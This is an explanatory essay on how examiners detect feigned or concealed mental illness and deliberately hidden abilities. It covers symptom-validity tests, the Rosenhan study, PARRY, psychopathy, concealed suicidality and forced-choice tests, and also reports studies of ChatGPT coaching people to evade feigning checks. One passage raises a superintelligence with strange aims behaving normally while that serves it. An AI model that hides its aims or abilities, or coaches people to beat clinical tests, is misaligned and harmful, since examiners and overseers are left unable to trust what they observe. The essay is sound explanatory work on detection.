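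One of the most widely used tests is the Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology, or SIMS. It has 75 true-or-false items and takes about fifteen minutes. The manual recommends a closer examination of anyone who scores above 14. Despite its name, the SIMS can't identify malingering as such, because it doesn't measure motives. It is also an imperfect test of rare symptoms, since some items describe common problems such as poor sleep.

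Researchers describe the accuracy of such a test by its *sensitivity*, the share of feigners it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of genuine cases it leaves unflagged. To measure either, they need to know who is feigning. In a simulation study they know because they asked some people to feign, but those people have little to lose if the test catches them. In a known-groups study they use another test or a clinician's judgement to sort real patients or defendants, who have something real at stake but may be sorted wrongly.

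How well a test appears to detect feigning depends greatly on which genuine cases the feigners are compared with. When Smith and Burger introduced the SIMS in 1997, they compared students who feigned with students who answered honestly. Most honest students have few psychiatric symptoms, so the two groups were fairly easy to tell apart. Edens and colleagues (2007) tested prison inmates, some from the general prison population and some from a psychiatric unit. Rogers, Robinson and Gillard (2014), in *The SIMS Screen for Feigned Mental Disorders*, studied psychiatric inpatients, most of whom had post-traumatic stress disorder. They asked some patients to answer honestly and others to exaggerate their disability.

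| Study | People tested | Flagged if above | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and Burger | Students | 14 | 96% | 88% |
| Edens and colleagues | General prison population | 14 | 90% | 97% |
| Edens and colleagues | Prison psychiatric unit | 14 | 85% | 40% |
| Rogers and colleagues | Psychiatric inpatients | 14 | 93% | 28% |
| Rogers and colleagues | Psychiatric inpatients | 44 | 60% | 98% |

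At the manual's cut-off, the SIMS is good at distinguishing people who report many symptoms from people who report few. It is much worse at distinguishing feigners from people who report many symptoms because they are very ill, which is what a psychiatrist usually needs to do.

### How many of the people flagged are feigning?

The usefulness of a positive result also depends on the *base rate*, the share of feigners among everyone tested. Suppose 25 of 100 inpatients are feigning and the SIMS performs as it did for Rogers and colleagues. With a cut-off of 14, it flags about 23 of the 25 feigners. Its specificity of 0.28 means it also flags 72% of the 75 genuine patients, or 54 people. Only about 30% of the 77 people it flags are feigning.

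A score above 14 has an evidence ratio of 0.72 divided by 0.93, or about 0.77, so it lowers the chance that a patient is genuine only from 75% to 70%. A score of 14 or less is more informative, because it clears 21 genuine patients and only about 2 feigners. Someone who scores that low is about 92% likely to be genuine. The SIMS is therefore more useful for ruling feigning out than for establishing it, although in this group it could clear fewer than a quarter of the patients.

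If the cut-off is raised to 44, the test flags only one or two genuine patients but misses 10 of the 25 feigners. Even at this cut-off, a flag would be less reliable on a ward where feigning is rare. If only 5 of 100 patients were feigning, the test would flag about 3 feigners and 2 genuine patients, so about two in five flags would be wrong.

In 34 studies of 8,844 clinical patients who weren't in a legal case, 36% failed the SIMS, a test for feigned symptoms. The test often flags very ill people who aren't exaggerating, which suggests that many of the patients who failed were just describing their illness, though it's possible that a third of ordinary patients do exaggerate.

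Choosing better questions can help. Rogers and colleagues applied two of the detection strategies to the SIMS. Their rare-symptoms scale uses the fifteen symptoms that fewer than 10% of the honest patients, but more than 25% of the feigners, reported. Claiming any one of them has an evidence ratio below 0.4. Several such claims together are stronger evidence, but not as strong as multiplying the ratios would suggest, because someone with one rare symptom is more likely to have another. The other scale uses thirteen pairs of symptoms that tended to be reported together by the feigners but not by the honest patients.

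In that study, both scales had a specificity of 0.98, and the sensitivity was 0.42 for rare symptoms and 0.67 for combinations. Because Rogers and colleagues chose the items from these patients' answers, the scales were likely to do worse on other people. In 2020 Edens and colleagues tested them on three older sets of answers. Palo Alto University's *Capacity to classify feigned symptoms of mental illness and/or cognitive impairment* reports that, with the recommended cut-offs, the scales found only 33% and 17% of the feigners in a sample of ordinary adults. Lower cut-offs raised both figures to about 65%. Among students, a lower cut-off caught 90% of those who feigned psychosis but only 45% of those who feigned depression, perhaps because most people know more about what depression is like.

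In the prison psychiatric unit, neither scale did significantly better than chance at identifying the inmates whom the staff suspected of feigning. Both did appreciably better when the researchers used Rogers's structured interview to decide who was feigning. The staff may have been wrong about many of the inmates. But the interview, like the scales, uses rare symptoms and unlikely combinations, so they can be expected to agree to some extent even if they all make the same mistakes.

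Other questionnaires mix genuine symptoms with invented ones. When forty patients in forensic psychiatric care answered one such questionnaire honestly, two scored above the more lenient cut-off for invented symptoms. This gives a specificity of 0.95 in people with serious disorders, although the sample was small.

### Rosenhan's pseudopatients

"On Being Sane in Insane Places" (*Science*, 1973), by the Stanford psychologist David Rosenhan, reports the most famous test of whether psychiatrists can recognize feigned madness. Rosenhan and seven other people without psychiatric disorders went to twelve American hospitals and said they heard unclear voices that seemed to say "empty", "hollow" and "thud". The pseudopatients gave false names and sometimes false occupations, but according to Rosenhan they told the truth about the rest of their lives. Once on the ward, they stopped feigning and said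 the voices had gone.

Every hospital admitted the pseudopatients. The doctors diagnosed schizophrenia in eleven cases and manic-depressive psychosis in the twelfth. The pseudopatients stayed for 7 to 52 days, 19 on average, and Rosenhan wrote that the staff never detected any of them. But during the first three stays, 35 of 118 patients on the admission wards said things like "You're not crazy", and some guessed that the pseudopatient was a journalist or a professor.

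Staff at a teaching hospital had heard about these results and doubted that their hospital could make the same mistake. Rosenhan told them that one or more pseudopatients would seek admission over the next three months. The staff then rated 193 new patients on how likely they were to be impostors. Forty-one were judged impostors with high confidence by at least one member of staff, and 23 were suspected by at least one psychiatrist. Rosenhan had sent nobody, so as far as he knew, all the suspicions were false. The warning made the staff expect more feigners, which had much the same effect as lowering the cut-off on a test.

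Robert Spitzer, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, replied in 1975 that Rosenhan had shown very little. A person who reports voices and asks to enter a psychiatric hospital is much more likely to be ill than to be a researcher. Spitzer quoted a comparison by the psychiatrist Seymour Kety. If Kety secretly drank a quart of blood and vomited it in an emergency room, the staff would probably diagnose a bleeding ulcer, and their mistake would not show that doctors can't diagnose ulcers.

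Spitzer also pointed out that the hospitals had discharged the pseudopatients with a diagnosis of schizophrenia "in remission". He asked other hospitals and found that doctors hardly ever gave real patients this diagnosis. He thought the pseudopatients' doctors had noticed that they had no remaining symptoms. Rosenhan's supporters can reply that someone in remission still has the label of schizophrenia. The doctors seem to have recognized that the pseudopatients were behaving normally, but not that they had never been ill.

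In *The Great Pretender* (2019), the journalist Susannah Cahalan questioned whether the study had happened as Rosenhan described it. Doctors had at first mistaken her own brain inflammation for a mental illness. She found the records of Rosenhan's 1969 hospital stay under the name David Lurie. According to them, he told the admitting doctor that he had tried to block out the voices with copper pots, that he could hear what other people were thinking, and that he had considered suicide. Those statements would have given the doctor far better grounds for admitting him than the single mild complaint reported in the article.

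Cahalan also tracked down two other participants, Bill Underwood and Harry Lando. Lando had enjoyed his stay and found the hospital helpful, and Rosenhan had left him out of the results. Cahalan searched for years but could not identify the remaining six pseudopatients, and she suspected that Rosenhan had invented at least some of them. Her suspicion is unproven, since their identities may just have been well hidden.

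Rosenhan, Underwood and Lando did get into psychiatric hospitals by feigning, so this was possible around 1970. The totals and averages, and the result from the warned hospital, depend on Rosenhan's word, which is hard to rely on after Cahalan's findings. Spitzer's main point doesn't depend on the study. Someone who falsely reports voices can say exactly what a patient would, so the report does little to tell them apart, and a doctor has to go by how rarely people feign to enter a hospital. Spitzer later led the work on the DSM's third edition (1980), which gave explicit criteria for each disorder and required signs of schizophrenia to have lasted at least six months. A feigner could still lie about the six months, but would have to give a longer account that doctors could check with family or employers.

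### A program that simulated paranoia

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, wrote a program called PARRY that answered typed questions as if it were a paranoid man, a 28-year-old post office clerk who had quarrelled with a bookmaker and now believed the Mafia was after him. The program kept running scores for fear, anger and mistrust. When it classified a remark as threatening, it raised the scores, and higher scores made its replies more hostile or evasive.

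Colby and colleagues described a test of PARRY in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1972. Eight psychiatrists each interviewed a real paranoid patient and a version of the program by teletype. The researchers did not tell them beforehand that one of the "patients" might be a program, and said the teletype was there to remove tone of voice and similar cues.

The researchers then posted transcripts of the interviews to 100 other psychiatrists and asked which patient was the program. Of the 41 who replied, 21 (51%) were right. They also asked 100 computer scientists, of whom 67 replied and 32 (48%) were right. Both results are consistent with guessing. With only 41 psychiatrists, though, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 36% to 66%, so the experiment doesn't rule out a modest ability to tell patient from program. The judges also couldn't ask their own questions, and the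 original interviewers had not been trying to detect a machine.

PARRY was far too simple to hold an ordinary conversation, but paranoia excused many of its failures. When it couldn't interpret a question, it could change the subject or ask why the interviewer wanted to know. Such a reply would be strange from a friend talking about the weekend, but it is quite likely from a paranoid patient, so its evidence ratio is not far from 1. A disorder gives a speaker more freedom to give replies that don't fit what the other person just said. Eugene Goostman's developers used the same kind of excuse when they presented their chatbot as a thirteen-year-old foreigner.

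Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, mocked Colby's test in a letter to a computing journal in 1974. He announced a program that simulated an autistic child who responded to nothing. The program didn't respond to anything either, so it could run on an electric typewriter with no computer attached. The joke is crude about autism, but its point is fair. If a disorder consists of *not* doing something, anything that can't do it will produce the same behaviour, so we can't infer the cause from the resemblance.

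PARRY, a simple program, could pass as paranoid, yet people who feign madness often fail the questionnaires. The difference is probably in how the examiner asks. In a free conversation, PARRY could keep returning to the Mafia and avoid everything else. On a questionnaire, a feigner has to answer about every symptom listed, including the rare ones, and the examiner knows how often real patients give each answer. A psychiatrist also designed PARRY's symptoms, whereas most feigners have to guess.

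### Can a chatbot coach people to feign?

Most of the detection strategies should work less well on people who know what patients are like. *Development of Cut Scores for Feigning Spectrum Behavior* reports that the usually large difference between feigners and patients shrinks to a moderate one when the feigners have had some education beforehand. But people who know a disorder well can still be caught, because that knowledge doesn't necessarily tell them how feigners overdo it. In a small 2013 experiment, Marko Jelicic and colleagues asked people with psychiatric expertise to feign psychosis, and the SIMS caught 92% of the feigners.

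Fuermaier and Niesten (2025), in *ChatGPT Helps Students Feign ADHD*, tested whether a chatbot's advice helps people feign attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder more than reading about its symptoms does. They used questions from 22 students to have ChatGPT write a short sheet on feigning the disorder in a clinical assessment. They then gave 110 other students questionnaires and tests of attention and memory. Of these, 42 were controls, 35 feigned ADHD after reading about its symptoms, and 33 feigned it after reading ChatGPT's sheet.

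The students with ChatGPT's advice exaggerated their symptoms less and did less badly on the tests than those who had only read about the symptoms. The differences were small to medium, but the checks for feigning caught fewer of the students with the advice. The experiment is good evidence that such advice can help people feign, at least with ADHD, whose symptoms are familiar from everyday life. It doesn't show how much advice would help someone feign psychosis in front of an experienced examiner, with a prison sentence at stake.

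*A Pilot Analysis Investigating the Use of AI in Malingering* (2025) examined a chatbot's answers about psychosis, without using it to coach anyone. In February 2024, the researchers asked ChatGPT 3.5 fifteen questions about mental illness, malingering and the insanity defence, five times each. Three forensic psychiatrists rated the answers, with 80% of ratings "accurate", 14% "partially accurate" and 6% "inaccurate". When asked to play a patient, the chatbot portrayed single symptoms reasonably well but was worse at combining them into a convincing illness. Rogers's symptom combinations are meant to catch a similar mistake. But ChatGPT 3.5 was already an old model, and there is little reason to expect the same weakness in current ones.

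Fuermaier and Niesten advise researchers and clinicians to be careful about sharing test materials, sample questions and scoring methods. Secrecy may keep a particular questionnaire useful for a while, but it can't keep the symptoms of mental illness out of a chatbot's training text. As more feigners learn what patients are like, their answers will have evidence ratios closer to 1. Examiners will probably have to rely more on comparing a person's story with records and accounts from people who know them, because this depends much less on the feigner's ignorance.

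## Can a disordered mind pass as sane?

An examiner who suspects someone of feigning madness can compare the claimed symptoms with those of real patients. Like most healthy people, someone hiding an illness claims no symptoms, so the examiner has much less to check. Hiding is also common. In Blanchard and Farber's 2016 survey of 547 current and former therapy patients, 54% said they had played down their distress to their therapist.

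### What "sane" means

Many English-speaking countries use versions of a legal test for insanity that English judges set out in 1843, after a jury acquitted Daniel M'Naghten of murdering the prime minister's secretary. Under the M'Naghten rules, a defendant is insane if a disease of the mind kept him from knowing what he was doing or that it was wrong. Psychiatrists seldom use "insane" as a diagnosis. The nearest clinical idea is losing contact with reality, as in delusions or hallucinations. In everyday speech, a sane person reasons soundly and has aims that other people can recognise as worth having.

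In one of the judges' own examples, a man is sane in one of these senses but not in another. He has the delusion that somebody has ruined his reputation and fortune, and kills that person in revenge. The judges held that he deserves punishment, since the killing would be a crime even if his belief were true. He is legally sane, because he knows that he is killing a man and that it is wrong, but he has lost contact with reality. By the everyday standard he is somewhere in between. Anyone can recognise revenge as an aim, and he may have planned it carefully, but he did not reach his belief by sound reasoning. He might have passed as sane for years before the killing just by never mentioning this belief.

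### Patients who chose how ill to look

In 1967 the psychologists Benjamin and Dorothea Braginsky tested whether long-term patients can control how ill they seem. They studied thirty men with schizophrenia who had each been in hospital for more than two years. Before an interview, ten of the men heard that it would help decide whether they were ready for discharge, ten that it would help decide whether they belonged on an open or locked ward, and ten that it was about their state of mind. The interviewer did not know which man had heard what.

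Three of the hospital's psychiatrists, who didn't know either, listened to short recordings of the interviews. They rated how ill each man was and how much control the hospital needed to keep over him. They judged the men who thought an open ward was at stake to be clearly less ill, and in less need of control, than the men in the other two groups, who seemed about equally ill.

The Braginskys concluded that the men wanted both to stay in hospital and to have the freedom of an open ward, and presented themselves to get both. An experiment from the year before supports this. Braginsky, Grosse and Ring gave patients a true-or-false questionnaire, telling some that "true" answers indicated illness and others that they indicated self-insight, which would help a patient get out. Long-stay patients answered "true" more often when told it indicated illness, and newcomers did so more often when told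 it indicated self-insight.

The 1967 experiment had only ten men in each group, all from one hospital. The psychiatrists heard a few minutes of tape and couldn't ask questions, and a patient can seem healthier than other patients without seeming sane. The prospect of discharge may also have frightened men who had lived in hospital for years and really made them worse, though such fear is a less likely explanation for the questionnaire results.

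Francis and Penn (2001), in *The Relationship between Insight and Social Skill*, cite the Braginskys' experiment and two later ones, from 1969 and 1971, as evidence that people with severe mental illness can manage the impression they make when they have a particular goal. A 1972 experiment, *Psychological deficit versus impression management in schizophrenic word association performance*, found this in only some patients. It compared twenty patients who tended to present themselves as healthy with twenty who tended to present themselves as sick, and told them different things about what their answers on a word-association test would mean. The healthy presenters changed their answers as predicted, but the sick presenters did not. This is likely because the sick presenters were more disturbed, though they may have been able to change their answers and not cared to.

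Hiding an illness probably also requires some awareness of it, since someone who thinks his beliefs are ordinary has no reason to keep quiet about them. Francis and Penn filmed 29 outpatients, most of them with schizophrenia, in two short conversations with students. Raters judged the patients who were more aware of their illness to be more socially skilled and less strange. Those patients also had milder symptoms, which may explain the difference. They talked about their illness more than the other patients did, even though they seemed best able to hide it.

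Some patients pass as sane without trying to. The psychologist Paul Meehl, in *Schizotaxia, Schizotypy, Schizophrenia* (1962), recalled that in several thousand hours of psychotherapy he had treated many schizoid and schizophrenic patients, "sometimes unknowingly except in retrospect". He later drew up a checklist of 25 signs for identifying such people when they have none of the textbook symptoms. If an experienced therapist can miss a disorder that the patient isn't hiding, a patient who wants to hide one may not need much acting skill.

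### Concealed suicidal thoughts

*Clinical Correlates of Inpatient Suicide* (Busch, Fawcett and Jacobs, 2003) reviewed the hospital charts of 76 patients who killed themselves on the ward or very soon after leaving it. Fifty of the charts recorded what the patient last said about suicidal thoughts, and 78% of those patients had denied having any. Twenty-one of the 76 had an agreement with staff not to harm themselves.

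The 78% figure alone doesn't show how much a denial should reassure us, because the study had no comparison group for measuring how often patients who survive also deny suicidal thoughts. If 78% of survivors deny them too, a denial has an evidence ratio of 1. An earlier study that Busch and colleagues cite suggests that the ratio may be close to 1 or even lower. It followed 954 patients, 25 of whom died by suicide, and the patients who did not kill themselves had expressed suicidal thoughts more often. Twenty-five deaths are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is reason enough to treat a denial as poor reassurance.

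Some of the denials in the charts may have been sincere. The patients' symptoms rose and fell during their last week, so someone might have meant a denial in the morning but not by night. One patient's notes for a single day record three denials and two promises to stay safe, along with pacing, hand-wringing and a stated fear of giving in to an impulse. The patient died after staff had begun checking every fifteen minutes.

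Severe anxiety or agitation appeared in 79% of the charts in the week before death, and Busch and colleagues suggest that staff should give it more weight. In *Risk factors proximate to suicide and suicide risk assessment*, Berman studied 157 patients who died by suicide, including some who had admitted suicidal thoughts when last asked and some who had denied them. Most of their records noted anxiety or agitation and poor sleep. These may be useful signs because a patient has less reason to hide poor sleep than a plan to die. But many psychiatric patients are anxious and sleep badly, and neither study shows how much more common this is among those who die by suicide.

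A denial can also affect what happens to the patient. Psychiatric News (2018) describes a study of 128 people treated at a trauma centre in Tennessee after surviving self-inflicted gunshot wounds. Of these, 29% denied attempting suicide. Some had presumably had accidents, but psychiatric staff found the circumstances suspicious in about 40% of the denials, for instance because a witness had given a different account or the patient's story had changed. Patients who denied an attempt were more than ten times as likely as those who acknowledged one to be sent home rather than to inpatient care.

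### Questionnaires for people who seem too healthy

Examiners check for feigned illness by asking about symptoms that hardly any patient has, and for hidden illness by asking about virtues that hardly anyone has. The MMPI personality questionnaire, for example, has had a "lie scale" since the 1940s, with items about small faults such as occasionally losing one's temper. Someone who denies nearly all of these faults may be unusually good, but is more likely to be trying to make a good impression.

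The lie scale is easy to see through. In 1946 Meehl and Starke Hathaway described a subtler one, called K. They took psychiatric patients whose questionnaire results looked normal, compared their answers with those of healthy people, and kept the items on which the two groups differed. This method doesn't require anyone to guess what a person with something to hide would say. Examiners add part of the K score to some of the illness scales to correct for what the person may have held back.

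A flattering answer may also be sincere, as when someone believes that all their decisions are good ones. Delroy Paulhus's Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, a 40-item questionnaire, therefore has separate scores for impression management and self-deception.

The main weakness of these questionnaires is that healthy people want to look good too. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 in 100 parents with a hidden disorder score high on a lie scale during a custody dispute, and that 40 in 100 healthy parents do as well. A high score then has an evidence ratio of 0.40 divided by 0.50, or 0.8. If the examiner was 90% sure that a parent was healthy, a high score should lower that only to about 88%, though it is still a good reason to distrust the parent's other answers.

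Keeping up a flawless front may cause strain that an observer could notice. *The impact of perfectionistic self–presentation on the cognitive, affective, and physiological experience* studied 90 patients who were each interviewed by a clinician. Those most concerned with seeming perfect felt more threatened before the interview and more distressed both before and after it. However, many people with nothing to hide are also nervous in interviews.

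### The mask of sanity

Hervey Cleckley, an American psychiatrist, described a different group of patients in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), whom he called psychopaths. They had no delusions, were rarely nervous, and talked with charm and intelligence. They could explain why their actions were wrong and promise convincingly to change. Then they went back to lying, stealing and deserting their families, often for almost no gain. Cleckley compared the psychopath to "a subtly constructed reflex machine which can mimic the human personality perfectly".

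These patients used words like "love" and "remorse" correctly, but he believed the words had no emotional meaning for them. He considered psychopathy a disorder as deep as psychosis, hidden from other people by normal speech and reasoning. The word "mask" is slightly misleading. Psychopaths lie about many things, but their clear reasoning is real, and they may not know that they have a deficit to hide.

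Robert Hare, the Canadian psychologist who devised the most widely used checklist for psychopathy, argues that psychopaths are sane. He says they are in touch with reality and know what they are doing, but lack concern for other people. The law is mostly consistent with this view. American courts usually don't accept a personality disorder as grounds for an insanity defence, and the Model Penal Code, on which many states have based their laws, excludes any abnormality that appears only in repeated crime or other antisocial conduct.

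Researchers can test one part of the dispute, which is whether psychopaths can tell right from wrong. Most people distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class, and say that hitting would still be wrong if no rule forbade it. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair found that psychopathic offenders in British secure hospitals did not make this distinction. But they treated the breaches of convention as moral wrongs too, and Blair suggested that they may have been trying to show how much they had reformed.

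Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl removed that incentive in a 2012 experiment with 109 offenders. They told the offenders that people consider half of the listed acts wrong even when no rule forbids them, and asked them to identify those acts, so calling everything wrong would no longer make a good impression. Offenders with high overall psychopathy scores did about as well as the others.

That is good evidence that psychopaths can meet the legal standard. Cleckley could reply that the offenders knew only what other people call wrong, much as a colour-blind man can learn that people call grass green. He could also point to how badly his patients looked after themselves, since we would expect someone who reasoned well and merely didn't care about others to avoid jail and keep his money. This is a real difficulty for Hare's view, but psychiatrists mostly meet the psychopaths who have got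 into trouble and may never see the more prudent ones. Psychopaths seem to be sane in the legal and clinical senses. Whether they are sane in the everyday sense depends on how much of their recklessness comes from poor reasoning rather than from not caring what happens.

### A man who could not prove he was sane

In *The Psychopath Test* (2011), the journalist Jon Ronson tells the story of a man he calls Tony, whom he met in Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital in England. *Are you crazy?*, a post on LessWrong, summarizes a radio version of the story. In the late 1990s Tony was under arrest for assaulting a homeless man and expected five to seven years in prison. Other prisoners told him that if he pleaded insanity he would spend a few months in a comfortable hospital. He put together an act from films he had seen, and the court believed it.

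Within a day of reaching the hospital, Tony realized his mistake. He tried taking part in therapy, and he tried refusing it. He dressed and behaved like a sane person, and when that failed he behaved as if he were incurable. More than a decade later he was still there. He complained to Ronson that the staff held everything against him. For example, he kept to his room because he didn't want to mix with murderers and rapists, and they wrote that he was withdrawn and aloof.

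The psychiatrists did believe that he had faked his madness. They kept him because they had concluded he was a psychopath, and they saw faking madness to escape prison as the kind of deceit to expect from one. So any proof that he had fooled the court also supported their diagnosis.

That inference may have been sound, but it is a mistake to count every possible behaviour in favour of a diagnosis. Let *D* be the diagnosis and *E* the observation that the man joins in therapy. Then

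P(*D*) = P(*E*) × P(*D* given *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(*D* given not *E*).

The present probability of the diagnosis is thus an average of the two probabilities it could have after the staff see whether he joins in, so those two can't both be higher than the present one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80 in 100 psychopaths would join in, hoping to impress the staff, and 50 in 100 other men would. Joining in has an evidence ratio of 0.50 divided by 0.80, or about 0.63, which counts against him. Refusing has a ratio of 0.50 divided by 0.20, or 2.5, which counts in his favour. If the staff count both joining in and refusing against him, they must be wrong about at least one.

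They could reasonably say that good behaviour proves little in a man who is good at deceiving people. Its likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so it should not change their opinion. They also had years of records. In *On being sane in insane places*, Rosenhan blamed the hospital environment more than callous staff for failures of this kind.

One commenter on the LessWrong post would tell the man that he is sane and that the hospital is holding him because he is dangerous. That seems the clearest explanation. The man was trying to prove that he had no delusions, which nobody at the hospital disputed, but talking sensibly could not show that he wouldn't attack someone. Ronson later reported that Broadmoor released him after fourteen years.

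The Soviet diagnosis of "sluggish schizophrenia", developed by Andrei Snezhnevsky and his colleagues in the 1960s, was much harder to disprove. Psychiatrists could apply it to people with no psychotic symptoms, on the assumption that the symptoms would appear later. The authorities used it to confine political dissidents, who had no way to refute it because the diagnosis allowed for a patient who seemed perfectly sane.

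### Would a lifelong pretence of sanity be sanity?

Suppose a woman is convinced that her neighbours are trying to poison her. She has noticed that people who say such things end up in hospital, so she never says them. When the neighbours bring her a cake, she thanks them warmly and throws it away after they leave. She keeps this up until she dies at ninety, and nobody suspects anything.

To manage this, she has to know what a person without her delusion would say, even in situations she hasn't prepared for. She has to see which of her beliefs others would find strange, and judge what the evidence would suggest to them. Those abilities are a large part of sound reasoning. So the argument that a perfect pretender to intelligence would have to be intelligent partly works here, because she must have much of the *capacity* for sane judgement.

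But she still believes that the cakes are poisoned, and she has been frightened for most of her life. Contact with reality is a state as well as an ability, and she can hide that she lacks it, much as Putnam's super-spartans hide their pain. So she has passed as sane without being sane in the clinical sense.

One could object that beliefs, unlike pains, are partly a matter of what people do. If she always ate the cakes, served them to her grandchildren and would have done the same with nobody watching, her belief in the poison might be no more than an unpleasant thought that she didn't accept. The objection is a good one against a pretence that would continue under all circumstances, but hers wouldn't, as anyone who searched her bins could have found out. Even if she ate the cakes because she feared the hospital more than the poison, she would still believe they were poisoned, and would act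 on that belief if she stopped fearing the hospital.

The mathematician John Nash, who had schizophrenia for many years, wrote after receiving the Nobel prize in 1994 that he had gradually begun to reject some of his delusional thinking intellectually. Someone who recovers in this way may behave just like the woman in the example. Nash and the woman both kept strange ideas out of their conversation, but Nash did so because he had stopped believing them. He wasn't pretending, even though staying sane took effort.

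In the legal sense, the woman is probably sane too. She knows what she is doing when she throws away a cake, and she would know that attacking the neighbours was wrong. In the everyday sense, she reasons well about everything except the poison, and anyone can recognise her aim of staying alive and out of hospital. Somebody with much stranger aims could also behave normally as long as it served them, and this possibility matters more with a superintelligence.

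Her neighbours had decades of evidence, but all of it came from situations where she had a reason to hide what she believed. If the hospital had closed when she was eighty, she might have told them about the poison the next day.

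## How can a hidden ability be told from a missing one?

The woman who thought her neighbours were poisoning her could hide her belief by keeping quiet. But someone hiding an ability on a test usually has to answer the questions and get enough of them wrong to look unable. Getting them wrong on purpose takes knowledge, which an examiner can sometimes detect.

In Plato's *Hippias Minor* (translated by Harold North Fowler in 1926), the teacher Hippias tells Socrates that Homer's Achilles is truthful and his Odysseus false, and that the two kinds of men are complete opposites. Socrates asks Hippias, who is an expert in arithmetic, to imagine being asked what three times seven hundred is. If Hippias wished to lie, he could give a wrong answer every time, because he knows the right one. An ignorant man who wished to lie might tell the truth by accident. The person best able to lie about numbers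 is therefore also best able to tell the truth about them, and Hippias agrees that the same is true of geometry and astronomy.

Socrates ends by suggesting that people who do wrong on purpose are better than those who do it by mistake, though he admits that he sometimes thinks the opposite. This confuses being good at arithmetic with being a good person. But his point about arithmetic is sound, and we can state it more exactly. Anyone who gets fewer answers right than a guesser would, except by luck, must have some information about which answers are right.

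This is only useful where a guesser would often be right. Socrates's example would make a poor test, because an ignorant man guessing a number would almost never hit on 2,100. A person can also be wrong every time without pretending, like a student who has mixed up stalactites and stalagmites and is asked which is which. And someone who knows the answers can deliberately get some of them right.

### Scoring worse than chance

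In a *forced-choice test*, every question has two possible answers, and people who don't know must guess. In 1975 the American psychologist Loren Pankratz and two colleagues described a test of this kind for patients whose deafness seemed to have no physical cause. In one version of such a test, the examiner switches on two lights in turn, plays a tone while one of them is on, and asks which light it was. A deaf patient will be right about half the time, while someone who hears the tone and keeps choosing the other light will be right much less often.

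Pankratz later used the method for numbness and memory loss. Examiners can also use it with a suspect who claims to have forgotten a crime. For example, they can ask whether the victim's coat was red or blue.

Suppose that such a test has 50 questions. Someone with no memory of the event will get 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. The probability of getting 15 or fewer right is

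P(*X* ≤ 15) = [C(50, 0) + C(50, 1) + … + C(50, 15)] / 2^50 ≈ 0.003,

where C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 50 answers are right. So only about 3 in 1,000 people with no memory would score that low.

To judge what a low score means, the examiner also needs to know how often feigners get one. If 40 in 100 feigners score 15 or less, the evidence ratio is 0.0033 divided by 0.40, or about 0.008. An examiner who thought real and feigned memory loss equally likely should then put the chance of real loss at under 1%. If only 4 in 100 feigners scored that low, the chance of real loss would still be only about 8%.

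The calculation assumes that the two answers look equally plausible to someone who knows nothing about the crime. If a coat was red but most people would guess blue, honest guessers would score below 25. Examiners can check for this by giving the questions to people who have never heard of the case. A very low score shows that the person has the information, but it's less clear that it shows deceit, because someone with conversion disorder might conceivably avoid the right answers without meaning to.

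### Feigners who answer at random

A feigner who realizes how the test works can mix right and wrong answers and score about 25. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that, in laboratory studies, checking for scores below chance has caught 40 to 60% of feigners and correctly cleared about 95% of genuine performers. Around 40% of the feigners in such studies said they had deliberately picked wrong answers, and 45 to 50% said they had mixed right and wrong answers.

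Feigners who expect a check are even harder to catch. Orthey and colleagues asked 79 students to feign red-green colour blindness and warned them that they would be tested. All but six said they mixed right and wrong answers. Real claimants have had time to prepare and perhaps a lawyer to advise them, so the 40 to 60% figure may be too optimistic outside the laboratory. A score near 25 is therefore weak evidence of real memory loss. If 60 in 100 feigners avoid a very low score, a higher score raises the chance of real loss only from 50% to about 62%.

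But people are bad at imitating chance. When they try to produce a random series of two options, they switch between them about 60% of the time, while a coin switches about 50% of the time. Orthey and colleagues used this to try to detect feigning among the 73 students who had mixed their answers. Each student saw a red and a green square 100 times and had to click on the green one. In the plain version of the test, the number of right answers did not distinguish the feigners from simulated guessers. The number of switches between right and wrong answers distinguished them only moderately. Given one feigner and one guesser, this measure would pick out the feigner 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

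An honest guesser may also switch sides too often, clicking left, right, left, right. But the computer placed the green square at random, so this habit produces no pattern in which clicks are correct. Only someone who can see the colours can produce such a pattern, just as only someone who knows the correct answers can reliably avoid them.

In another version, Orthey and colleagues made some pairs of squares more faded than others. The fading should make no difference if red and green look alike to a person. Of the 36 feigners who took this version, 10 scored noticeably differently on the vivid and faded pairs. Chance would produce such a difference in about 5% of guessers, or about two in 36. Six of the ten did better on the vivid pairs and four did worse, so they had different ideas about how colour-blind people see. The number of switches was not a reliable sign in this version.

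Even these checks would not catch a feigner who closed her eyes and clicked. She would really be guessing, so her answers could not distinguish her from someone unable to see the colours.

### Tests that look harder than they are

Another approach is to give people a task that looks difficult but is easy even for genuine patients. The Swiss psychologist André Rey had published tests of this kind by 1964. In one, the examiner stresses that there are fifteen different items to remember and shows them for only ten seconds. The items form simple sequences such as A, B, C and 1, 2, 3, so there is little to memorize. According to *Effort, symptom validity testing, performance validity testing and traumatic brain injury*, Rey's tests were so basic that even patients with significant neurological damage could manage them. Later psychologists combined this idea with forced choice.

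The best-known test for feigned memory loss is the Test of Memory Malingering. As *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia* describes it, the examiner shows the person 50 drawings of common objects, then tests recognition of each one with a forced choice. The examiner repeats both steps, and fifteen minutes later tests recognition once more without first reshowing the drawings. A score below 45 on the second or delayed test suggests feigning.

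A guesser would score about 25, so someone who scores 40 has clearly remembered most of the drawings. That is still suspicious, because patients with real brain disorders usually do better. This comparison catches feigners who would never score below chance, but it depends on knowing how genuine patients perform. A person with advanced dementia might honestly score below 45. *Using the yes/no recognition response pattern to detect memory malingering* cites a study in which up to 44.6% of people claiming compensation had abnormal scores on such tests, and it would be rash to conclude that nearly half of them were lying.

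Feigners also misjudge which questions a real patient would find hard. Orthey and colleagues describe how Hiscock and Hiscock tested a patient they suspected of feigning. He had to remember a five-digit number for five, ten or fifteen seconds, then pick it out from two. A five-year-old did better than chance at all three intervals. The patient scored at chance after five seconds and below chance after ten and fifteen, apparently because he thought a longer wait should make him forget more.

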